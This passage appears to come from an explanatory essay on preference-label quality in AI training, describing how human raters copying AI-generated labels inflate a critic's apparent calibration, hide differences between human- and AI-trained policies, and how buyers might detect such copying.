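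Labels that always match the critic's picks also make it look better calibrated than it is. If a critic gives its picks a probability of 0.9 and honest people agree with 78% of them, it is overconfident by 12 points. If a fifth of the labels always match the critic's picks and the rest are honest, measured agreement rises to 82.4% and the gap shrinks to 7.6 points. Recalibrating the critic on these labels would therefore leave it overconfident.

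If human raters copy labels from an AI model, the policy trained on their labels will be more like the one trained on AI labels, which hides part of any difference between them. Google's comparison largely avoids this problem because OpenAI and Anthropic collected its human labels before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when raters had few capable models to copy. New experiments don't have that protection, and the risk grows as developers rely on smaller sets of human annotations to anchor their critics, since a few contractors could then supply a large share of the data.

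Giving the same pairs to several raters would help a buyer find copied labels. GPT-4's repeated labels in *AlpacaFarm* were much more consistent than people's, so it would be suspicious if raters almost never disagreed on close pairs. But careful raters with detailed instructions also agree more often, so the buyer would need to ask the raters to explain some of their choices in a live call before drawing a conclusion.
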